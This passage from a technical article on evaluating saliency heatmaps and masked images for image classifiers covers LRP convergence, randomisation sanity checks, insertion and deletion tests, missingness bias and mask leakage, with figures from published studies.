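The effect on a mask is easiest to see if you write the whole backward pass as one multiplication. Let v be the list of starting relevances in the top layer, with the logit at the chosen class and 0 everywhere else. Each layer multiplies this list by a table of shares. Multiplying all these tables together gives a single table C, so the heatmap is R = Cv. When every share is non-negative, C approaches the form cγᵀ as the number of layers grows, where c is a fixed pattern of pixels and γ a fixed list of weights for the classes. The heatmap is then

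R = c (γᵀv)

The term in brackets is a single number. Changing the class changes this number but not the pattern c. Dividing by the largest score to make a mask cancels the number and leaves c / max(c), which does not depend on the class.

The pattern c still depends on the photograph and on the weights of the lower layers, so a masked image made with α1β0 is more than an edge-detected photograph. It can show what the lower layers respond to, but little about how the later layers use that information to choose a class.

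Real networks have a finite number of layers, so *When Explanations Lie* measured how close they come to this limit. For 200 images, it passed different random relevances down from the top layer and compared the results using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores have the same pattern. Most of the modified backpropagation methods, including α2β1, reached at least 0.99. With α1β0, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in a network with only six layers. α5β4, which gives negative contributions much more weight, slowed the convergence on VGG-16 but made the heatmaps noisier.

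The same effect appears in a photograph of a cat and a dog. The study computed α1β0 heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 and scaled each to between 0 and 1. The absolute differences between the two heatmaps added up to 0.000371, less than a tenth of one brightness step on an ordinary screen, so the two masked images would look identical.

Using the ε-rule in every layer avoids this problem, but in a ReLU network that amounts to gradient times input, so the photograph's own structure can dominate instead.

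Combining rules helps only partly. With proportional rules in the fully connected layers and αβ-rules in the convolutional layers, VGG-16 heatmaps changed when the study randomised the top layers. But mostly, broad areas became stronger or weaker and the fine detail inside them did not change. That could still be enough for a mask to darken the dog and keep the cat. The combination worked less well on ResNet-50, where the convolutional layers alone made the patterns converge.

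The problem persists in newer methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that heatmaps from SplitLRP, the LRP variant it introduces, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with those from the original network.

### Is the randomisation test fair?

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* is the main reply from LRP's developers. Its authors include Montavon, Samek and Müller, who wrote the 2017 tutorial. They accept that a heatmap should depend on the network's weights but object to using the randomization test to rank methods.

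The researchers begin with two kinds of test that gave conflicting results. On three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly when the researchers randomised the top layers. But when they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred copies, the same methods found regions that mattered more to the classifier than those found by gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

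One reason for the contradiction is that noisy heatmaps score well in the randomisation test. The test counts low similarity as success, and two heatmaps of unrelated noise have about the lowest similarity possible. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, so noise can account for part of their good result. This problem affects rank correlation and squared differences as well as SSIM. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites this research and leaves SSIM out of its randomisation test, but still uses rank correlation.

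Normalisation can also affect the result. Adebayo and colleagues divided each heatmap by its largest absolute value, which comes from a single pixel and can vary greatly from one random network to the next. Measures that depend on the size of the scores may therefore change for reasons unrelated to the pattern. The reply proposes dividing by the square root of the average squared score instead. Neither choice affects rank correlation.

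The other main objection is that randomising only the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers respond strongly to the bird and weakly to the sky, random weights above them will usually still give the bird more influence. For two equally large groups of inputs to a neuron, suppose every activation in the first is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the second group's is larger is at most

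P = 1/2 − arctan(10)/π ≈ 0.03

An accurate heatmap should then still highlight the bird. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, have a similar effect. When the researchers randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits before and after remained clearly correlated, so an accurate heatmap should not have changed much. The LRP heatmap barely changed.

This explains why we should expect some similarity, but it doesn't justify the identical heatmaps that α1β0 produces for the cat and the dog. That comparison uses a trained network with all its weights intact, and the two logits depend on different weights in the top layer.

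The outcome also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), each image contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Heatmaps from trained networks highlighted that object and looked clearly different from those of a random network, even with guided backpropagation. Heatmaps from trained and random networks are hard to tell apart when a photograph has one central object, because both are likely to fall on it.

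How much a heatmap depends on the model's weights also varies with the type of network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised the weights of three networks that locate objects in photographs and judged by eye how much the heatmaps changed. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN, with higher scores meaning greater sensitivity to the weights. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation discards no negative signals there and works like plain gradients. The ratings cover only 15 detections.

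*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends these methods differently, arguing that they show the input information used in the decision, not a score for each input. If that is right, the pictures may still be useful to look at, but turning them into masks misreads them, since masking uses every value as a score.

### Revised tests since 2024

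In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test with two new versions. The first averages each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the photograph before measuring similarity. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, to remove strong responses in the lower layers.

Reducing the noise took away some of the gradient methods' advantage but barely affected guided backpropagation and α1β0. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The criticism about noise is therefore correct, but removing noise this way closed only about a tenth of the gap.

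Their second version avoids comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

Here e is the original heatmap, ê is the one from the random network, and ξ is the entropy of the scores, which is high when they are spread evenly over many different values. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, q is 0.25. Calculating q needs only one random network, but the result does not depend on where the scores are in the image. If randomisation moved the same scores from the cat to the dog, q would be 0, although the masked image would change completely.

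Many researchers still use the original test. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images of apple leaves. The table shows the rank correlation with the original heatmap as more layers became random. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph.

| Randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
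| Last feature block too | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Upper blocks too | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, and that much of its heatmap comes from the image itself. The objection about surviving responses applies here, since the lower blocks were intact in the first two rows. But Grad-CAM's heatmap changed much more on the same network. SmoothGrad was also better at locating the diseased spots on the leaves, so a heatmap can mark the right place without depending much on the layers that make the diagnosis.

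### Letting classes compete for pixels

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tried to fix the heatmaps instead of the test. They noticed that a handwritten 3 was clearly visible in the gradient-times-input heatmaps for every digit, including 5 and 7. They therefore compute a heatmap for every class and compare the classes' scores at each colour value. The chosen class keeps a positive score only if no other class has a higher score there, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. All other scores become 0.

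If a pixel scores 0.50 for "zebra" and 0.35 for "elephant", it keeps its full 0.50 in the zebra heatmap, whereas subtracting the two heatmaps would leave 0.15. If the scores are instead 0.30 and 0.45, the pixel turns black in the masked image for "zebra".

With random weights, every class is about equally likely to win any given colour value. In a network with 1,000 classes, only around 150 of the 150,528 colour values in a photograph would keep a positive score for any one class, so the masked image would be almost black. Gupta and Arora got nearly blank heatmaps when they randomised any layer of VGG-19. In a trained network, the predicted class's logit is often two to four times as high as the others, which helps the class keep enough pixels for a useful picture.

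However, the method passes the test partly because almost any random scores would lose a competition among 1,000 classes. It also removes evidence that several classes share, and it needs a heatmap for every class. It can't help with α1β0 heatmaps that have fully converged. These differ only in their total, so the class with the highest logit would win every pixel, and the masked image for that class would not change.

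### A control you can run

You can check a masked image by making a few more from the same photograph.

1. Compute the heatmap for the class you want to explain, such as "zebra". Drop the negative scores, choose an upper limit, such as the 99th percentile, and make the masked image.
2. Do the same for another class, using the limit from step 1. Choose one that is also in the photograph, such as "elephant", and then one that isn't, such as "teapot".
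3. Replace all the network's weights with random ones, including the added constants and any stored averages used for normalisation. Compute the heatmap for "zebra" again and mask the photograph using the same limit.
4. Repeat step 3 with several sets of random weights, and place all the masked images side by side with their plain masks.

If the pictures for "elephant" and "zebra" look alike, neither shows why the network scored one animal higher than the other. If a network with random weights produces a picture like the trained network's, the structure in both probably comes from the photograph or the network's design, not from training.

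Both comparisons are necessary. Randomising the whole network also changes the lower layers, so an α1β0 heatmap may change and appear to pass, even though it is the same for every class in the trained network. Comparing classes reveals this, but the result can be hard to interpret if the two classes share evidence. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which used a similar comparison on remote-sensing images, warns that a shared class can dominate both explanations and make them look more alike than they should.

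The fixed limit prevents weak scores from looking strong, but it can also hide a match between the heatmaps. If the logit for "zebra" is 12 in the trained network and 0.3 in the random one, the same LRP pattern would be forty times weaker in the second heatmap and look black. A negative logit can also hide a match, because it makes all the α1β0 scores negative and they disappear when you drop negative scores. *When Explanations Lie* therefore also compared the original heatmap with an inverted copy of the new one. You can detect the match in both cases by calculating the rank correlation between the raw heatmaps, with the sign reversed if necessary.

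It also helps to compare each heatmap with the photograph's brightness. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather-forecasting networks, compares the trained network's explanation with five from random networks, and both kinds with the input. If heatmaps from the trained and random networks resemble each other and the photograph, the photograph probably explains their similarity.

A clear difference in both comparisons is still weak evidence in favour of a heatmap, because a mask of fresh random noise would produce one too. Testing whether the visible pixels mattered to the classifier requires changing them and measuring its response.

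## What happens when the masked image is given back to the classifier

If a mask keeps what the classifier used, the classifier should still recognise the object in the masked image. Testing this takes only one more run of the network, but the result also depends on the fill value, the mask's outline and how much of the photograph the mask leaves visible.

### Sufficient and necessary pixels

A group of pixels is sufficient for a decision if the classifier makes the same decision from those pixels alone. It is necessary if the decision changes when you remove only those pixels. If a classifier can recognise a boat by either its sail or its hull, the sail is sufficient but not necessary, because the classifier can still recognise the boat by its hull when the sail is removed.

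| Visible parts | Probability of "boat" |
|---|---|
| Sail and hull | 0.95 |
| Sail only | 0.92 |
| Hull only | 0.90 |
| Neither | 0.03 |

The sail is sufficient but not necessary, because the probability is still 0.90 without it. The same is true of the hull. A masked image that shows only the sail would pass the test, although the hull also contributed to the decision. If you covered only the sail, you might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores it. For another classifier, each cue might be necessary but not sufficient, with a probability of 0.95 for the two together and 0.10 for either alone.

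Insertion tests measure sufficiency and deletion tests measure necessity. If M is 1 for the k highest-scoring pixels and 0 elsewhere, and b is the fill, the classifier receives

Insertion: M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ b

Deletion: (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ b

The program raises k step by step and averages the class probability over all steps. A good heatmap has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Both scores depend only on how the heatmap ranks the pixels, so a heatmap can score well and still make a poor mask.

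### Measuring the drop in confidence

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) used masked images to compare its method with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM averages gradients, which gives a low weight to a feature that is active in only a small area. In the paper's example, three feature maps with 15, 4 and 2 active cells out of 80 get the weights 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. Grad-CAM++ would weight all three equally, so that small objects and second copies of an object don't fade from the heatmap.

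They multiplied each heatmap into its photograph, ran VGG-16 on the result and calculated

Average drop = (100 / N) Σ_i max(0, Y_i − O_i) / Y_i

Here N is the number of photographs, Y_i is the classifier's confidence in the class when given photograph i, and O_i is its confidence when given the masked version. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50 per cent. A rise counts as 0, so it can't offset a fall for another photograph. Rises are counted separately.

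| | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average drop | 46.56 | 36.84 |
| ImageNet, share of images with a rise | 13.42 | 17.05 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007, average drop | 28.54 | 19.53 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007, share of images with a rise | 21.43 | 18.96 |

Confidence dropped less with Grad-CAM++ than with Grad-CAM on both collections. On PASCAL VOC, however, masking with Grad-CAM++ raised the confidence less often. Chattopadhyay and colleagues still present these results as further support for Grad-CAM++, their method.

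The Grad-CAM++ paper also reports a test in which 13 people compared images masked with Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM, for 250 photographs, and said which version better described the object. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 of 250 points, Grad-CAM received 56.08, and the rest went to "same". People may prefer to see more of the object, so this preference is weak evidence about what the network used.

The average drop has a similar weakness, because a mask that hides less usually lowers the classifier's confidence less. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM. Its mask is 1 everywhere except for the top left cell, which is 0. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15 per cent with VGG-16, compared with 26.13 per cent for the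 best real method, Score-CAM.

On VGG-16, they report an average mask value of about 0.26 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.16 for Grad-CAM. On ResNet-50, the values were 0.44 and 0.22. Some of the smaller drop with Grad-CAM++ may therefore come from showing more of the photograph rather than from choosing better pixels.

The same method can get quite different results in two studies. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report a drop of 46.56 per cent for Grad-CAM with VGG-16 on ImageNet, while Poppi and colleagues report 66.42 per cent for the same combination. The two studies may have used different trained weights, image preparation or mask scaling, so a drop reported in one paper isn't a reliable benchmark for another.

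Insertion doesn't always expose Fake-CAM either. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored 35.70 per cent on insertion, far above Grad-CAM's 19.56 and close to Grad-CAM++'s 36.60. Deletion, where lower is better, did expose it. Fake-CAM scored 32.87 per cent, while the real methods scored at most 11.59.

Poppi and colleagues propose combining three properties in one score, ADCC:

ADCC = 3 / (1/C + 1/(1 − K) + 1/(1 − D))

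D is the average drop as a fraction, and K is the mask's complexity, which is high when the mask keeps a lot of the image. C is coherency, the correlation between the original heatmap and a new one computed from the masked image. For Grad-CAM++ on VGG-16, C is 0.893, K is 0.263 and D is 0.329, for a score of about 0.756. Fake-CAM scores almost 0 because its complexity is 1.

This catches masks that keep everything, but *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) found that naive heatmaps can have both a low average drop and low complexity. The average drop is still widely used, according to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026).

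### When masking makes the classifier almost perfect

*Attribution Mask* (Lee and Chang, 2021) reports results for a version of VGG-16 without added constants on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. The network classified 91.5 per cent of the original photographs correctly. After repeated masking, it classified up to 99.9 per cent correctly without further training.

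Their attribution method multiplies the gradient by the sign of each input value instead of the value itself. They min-max rescale the scores, multiply the input by them and compute a new heatmap from the masked image. They then repeat these steps with the new heatmap. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Rounds of masking | Gradient times sign | Gradient times input | Guided backpropagation |
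|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| 1 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 85.8 |
| 2 | 98.2 | 96.3 | 69.8 |
| 5 | 99.7 | 87.0 | 13.7 |
| 10 | 99.8 | 63.6 | 10.9 |

Lee and Chang conclude that their masks filter out parts of the image unrelated to the label, but they compute each mask for the photograph's correct label, whatever the network predicted. If the network classifies a cat as a dog, the mask keeps the pixels that raise the logit for "cat", which gives the network information about the correct label.

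In a simple example, a network takes two pixels as input, both with the value 1. The logit for "cat" is twice the first pixel and the logit for "dog" is three times the second, so the network predicts "dog". The gradient for "cat" is (2, 0), which becomes the mask (1, 0). The masked image has logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", so the network now predicts "cat". A mask computed for "dog" would likewise leave only the "dog" logit above zero, and the network would predict "dog".

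The rise in accuracy from 91.5 to 99.8 per cent after masking is a warning sign. A mask that preserved every decision would also preserve the mistakes, so the accuracy would not change. The rise means that masking corrected nearly all of the wrong decisions, which is impossible in practice without knowing the labels. To check for leakage, you could compute the masks for randomly chosen wrong labels. If the network then gives those wrong answers, the masks are causing them.

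Lee and Chang also trained new networks on the masked photographs. One of them, a large residual network, improved from 95.1 to 100.0 per cent. They take this as evidence that masked images are easier for any network to classify. But they had used the correct labels to mask the test photographs too, so the new networks could have learned to read the label from the mask. A weaker teacher network produced slightly better masks, which also fits this explanation. A seven-layer network that was right only 83.3 per cent of the time reached 99.9 per cent after two rounds, compared with 98.2 for VGG-16.

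### Black patches that look like a crossword

A wrong answer on an ordinary masked image can also be misleading. The classifier was trained on whole photographs, which rarely show objects surrounded by black, so the black areas themselves may cause the error.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this effect missingness bias. They divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and ran ResNet-50 on the photographs with more and more patches blacked out. When half the patches were black, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". ResNet-50 classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black.

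ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions mostly had little to do with the original class. If a classifier no longer predicts the original class for a masked image, you can't tell whether the mask hid important pixels or the black areas themselves changed the prediction.

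The bias also affects comparisons between heatmaps. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, a method that scores regions of an image by switching them on and off. They gave ResNet-50 images with the top-scoring patches removed, according to four explanations: its own, one from a copy trained with a different random start, one from a vision transformer, and a random one. ResNet-50 changed its predictions at about the same rate for all four, so the test didn't distinguish a real explanation from a random one. LIME explanations computed with eight different fill colours agreed with each other little more than random explanations would.

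With a vision transformer, a program can avoid this problem by leaving out a patch's token instead of painting the patch black. A small transformer tested this way usually kept its prediction or changed to a related class, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Its own LIME explanation also did better than the other three. But a token is either present or absent, so the method doesn't work for a soft mask that leaves a patch at half brightness.

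The other remedy is to train the classifier on images with missing patches. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, and the removal test could then distinguish the network's own explanation from the others. But the retrained network is not the one you wanted to explain, and it may use different evidence.

### What the outline gives away

A mask's outline can also help a classifier recognise an object, even without the pixels inside it. For example, a mask might keep every pixel of an aeroplane and black out the sky. If you then replaced the aeroplane with plain grey, its outline would still suggest an aeroplane. Deleting the aeroplane instead causes the same problem, because it leaves an aeroplane-shaped hole.

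Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the mask's outline reveals about the class. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict the class from the masks alone, with 1 for each pixel kept and 0 for each pixel removed. The masks carried almost as much information about the class as the masked images used in the usual test.

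This leakage is most serious when researchers retrain a classifier on masked images, since it can then learn which class each outline indicates. A classifier trained only on ordinary photographs has not learned this, but it may still recognise a familiar silhouette. Leakage can make a mask seem better than it is and missingness bias can make it seem worse, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

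ROAD, a test by Rong and colleagues, makes the outline harder to see by replacing each removed pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little noise, instead of a fixed colour. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applied ROAD to three ImageNet classifiers with three random seeds. The results varied by no more than 0.003, so the added noise doesn't make the test unreliable.

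### The same heatmaps with three fills

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) trains a network called AHA to produce heatmaps that score well on deletion and insertion. The paper compares AHA with other methods on a vision transformer, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and three fills. Each table cell gives the deletion score, the insertion score and the average drop in per cent, all for the predicted class.

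| Method | Black | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 / 0.456 / 90.2 | 0.280 / 0.488 / 86.4 | 0.323 / 0.550 / 76.4 |
| MDA | 0.134 / 0.577 / 59.8 | 0.141 / 0.601 / 50.0 | 0.192 / 0.656 / 36.2 |
| ViT-CX | 0.149 / 0.527 / 17.2 | 0.164 / 0.562 / 10.8 | 0.213 / 0.625 / 9.7 |
| TIS | 0.121 / 0.598 / 14.2 | 0.133 / 0.628 / 11.5 | 0.173 / 0.688 / 8.0 |
| AHA | 0.120 / 0.569 / 18.2 | 0.133 / 0.599 / 16.4 | 0.162 / 0.666 / 13.1 |

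TIS and ViT-CX score patches by changing or removing tokens and observing the output. MDA searches for the best order of patches for each photograph separately.

The choice of fill often matters more than the choice of method. AHA's insertion score rises by 0.097 when the fill changes from black to blur, while the gap between AHA and TIS is never more than 0.03. Blurring leaves rough shapes and colours in the image, so the classifier does better with the same pixels missing. This also raises the deletion scores.

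Some rankings also change with the fill. TIS has a smaller average drop than ViT-CX with black or blur, but a larger one with the average colour. MDA has a better insertion score than AHA with black or the average colour, but not with blur.

MDA also shows that a good ranking can make a poor mask. With black as the replacement colour, its deletion and insertion scores are close to those of TIS, but the classifier loses 59.8 per cent of its confidence on MDA's masked images, compared with 14.2 per cent on those from TIS. This is probably because MDA's heatmap values, once scaled, leave too much of the useful area dark. A different scaling could improve the masked image without changing the ranking.

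A fill designed to prevent leakage can also reverse a ranking. Schinagl and colleagues tested four of the methods on 5,000 photographs that the transformer classified with high confidence. The middle column of the next table uses blur for insertion and black for deletion. ROAD compares the results of removing the least relevant pixels first and removing the most relevant first. Higher is better in both columns.

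| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD difference |
|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 |

MDA is clearly ahead of TIS in the first comparison but behind it in the second. AHA leads in both, which suggests that its advantage doesn't come only from training on the first kind of test.

However, AHA learns to explain one classifier and can be wrong about another. Schinagl and colleagues trained a second version of the transformer on photographs in which every pair of sunglasses appeared with a small white circle. AHA had been trained to explain only the original transformer, and at first it highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. The circle became prominent in its heatmaps only after they adjusted AHA to the new transformer in a few extra steps.

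### Searching for a mask

All these masks start from a heatmap. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, instead search for a mask directly. For each photograph, a program adjusts the mask values little by little and watches the classifier's score f. To find a small area that preserves the decision, it minimises

λ Σ_i m_i − f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b)

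The first term penalises a large mask and the second rewards a high score. The number λ sets the balance between them. To find a small area whose removal destroys the decision, the program minimises

λ Σ_i (1 − m_i) + f(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b)

In the boat example, the first search could stop at the sail, because adding the hull would enlarge the mask for little gain. The second search would have to remove both the sail and the hull. An LRP heatmap would ideally show both, each with its share of the relevance. An optimised mask is therefore better for finding which parts of the image are enough for the classification, but it can leave out cues that contributed.

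You can't use the classifier's score as independent evidence for an optimised mask, since the program chose the mask to get that score. The search may even exploit odd weaknesses of the network, so researchers usually add a penalty for ragged masks. Schinagl and colleagues took a similar precaution when training AHA. They ranked whole regions instead of single pixels, using a grid that varied in size and position.

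### Sufficient pixels that look like nothing

In *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) looked for small groups of pixels that are enough on their own for a classifier to make a confident prediction. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 still made confident predictions when 95 per cent of the image was missing. People couldn't recognise anything in the remaining pixels, about 51 of 1,024.

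These pixels keep their original values, so they aren't adversarial changes designed to fool the network. Carter and colleagues found that such pixels contain enough of the dataset's real statistical regularities to train a new network that is accurate on test images. On ImageNet, they found that pixels near the image border could be sufficient.

A mask can therefore pass the test without producing a pattern. Even a recognisable masked image doesn't show which visible pixels the classifier used. If the image shows a complete frog and the classifier still labels it "frog", the network may have used the frog's eyes and legs, or a few dozen scattered pixels that happened to be visible. The test only establishes that something in the visible area was enough to produce that label.

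### Training the classifier together with its masks

In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) avoid much of the missingness problem by training a classifier on masked images from the start. One network generates a mask from the photograph, and a ResNet-18 classifies both the photograph and the masked image. The fill is random noise with the same average and spread of values as the photograph.

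The table compares the accuracy in per cent with that of an ordinary ResNet-18.

| Collection | Ordinary network | New network, full image | New network, masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.22 | 69.76 | 68.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.47 | 73.81 | 67.04 |
| Lung CT scans | 71.95 | 71.20 | 71.22 |
| Brain MRI scans | 88.16 | 87.07 | 86.02 |

On ImageNet, masking lowers accuracy slightly, although the average mask value is only about 0.5. Unlike Lee and Chang's masks, these masks don't depend on the correct label when the network classifies a new photograph, so the result is more credible.

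The training has to force the masks to be selective. When Formby and colleagues removed the penalty for keeping too much of the image, the masks for CIFAR-100 turned almost uniformly white, as in Fake-CAM, and the accuracy on masked images rose to 74.92 per cent. Their penalty pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, because the network could reduce a simple penalty on the sum of the values by dimming the whole image evenly.

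This still doesn't work equally well on all images. Ultrasound scans have large black backgrounds, so the network could meet the target by masking the background and keeping most of the rest.

Formby and colleagues placed ImageNet objects on new backgrounds. The new network correctly classified 59.97 per cent of the masked images, and the ordinary network correctly classified 57.23 per cent of the unmasked ones. The masks therefore removed some of the distracting background.

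Formby and colleagues say that their masks show what was sufficient, not everything that contributed. Even this claim is slightly too strong if the outlines of the masks leak information about the class. That could happen because the mask-drawing network sees the whole photograph and learns from the classifier's mistakes, so it could learn to draw outlines that signal the class. Training another network on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did, would test this. The masks also don't depend on a chosen class, so they can't show why the classifier labeled an image "zebra" rather than "elephant".

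### Comparing the mask with a useless one

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, examined a detector that judges whether photographs in online shop reviews are AI-generated. They compared 17 heatmap methods with a random heatmap by blurring the regions each scored highest and measuring how far the detector's logit fell. Like the random heatmap, two of the 17 were controls that ignored the detector. One highlighted edges in the image, and the other highlighted a blob in the centre.

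Twelve methods did reliably better than the random heatmap on 200 photographs with local AI edits, and eight did on 60 fully generated images. Covering regions one at a time did well on both sets, while Grad-CAM++ showed no advantage on either. Neither control beat the random heatmap, and the central blob did worse than random on the generated images.

The result depended heavily on the detector. An earlier version had classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no method beat the random heatmap on it. The test can measure very little when the detector hardly reacts to the edits. On this earlier detector, changing the fill from blur to the average colour reversed the advantage of the methods that score whole regions. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat that comparison on the final detector.

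The edge detector did no better than random in the deletion test, but it had the best result in the pointing game among the methods that produced usable heatmaps for all 200 photographs. Its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the edited area 65 per cent of the time.

To make a similar comparison for a single masked image, you can take masks made for other photographs, scale them to the same average value as your own, and apply them to your photograph before running the classifier. If your own mask leaves the probability of "boat" at 0.90 and the others leave it at 0.85, the high score is little evidence that your mask kept anything important. If the others leave it at 0.20, your mask has probably kept something important. Repeating the comparison with black, average-colour and blurred fills shows whether the difference depends on the fill. Applying the inverted mask, 1 − m, tests whether the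 classifier still predicts "boat" without the pixels you kept.
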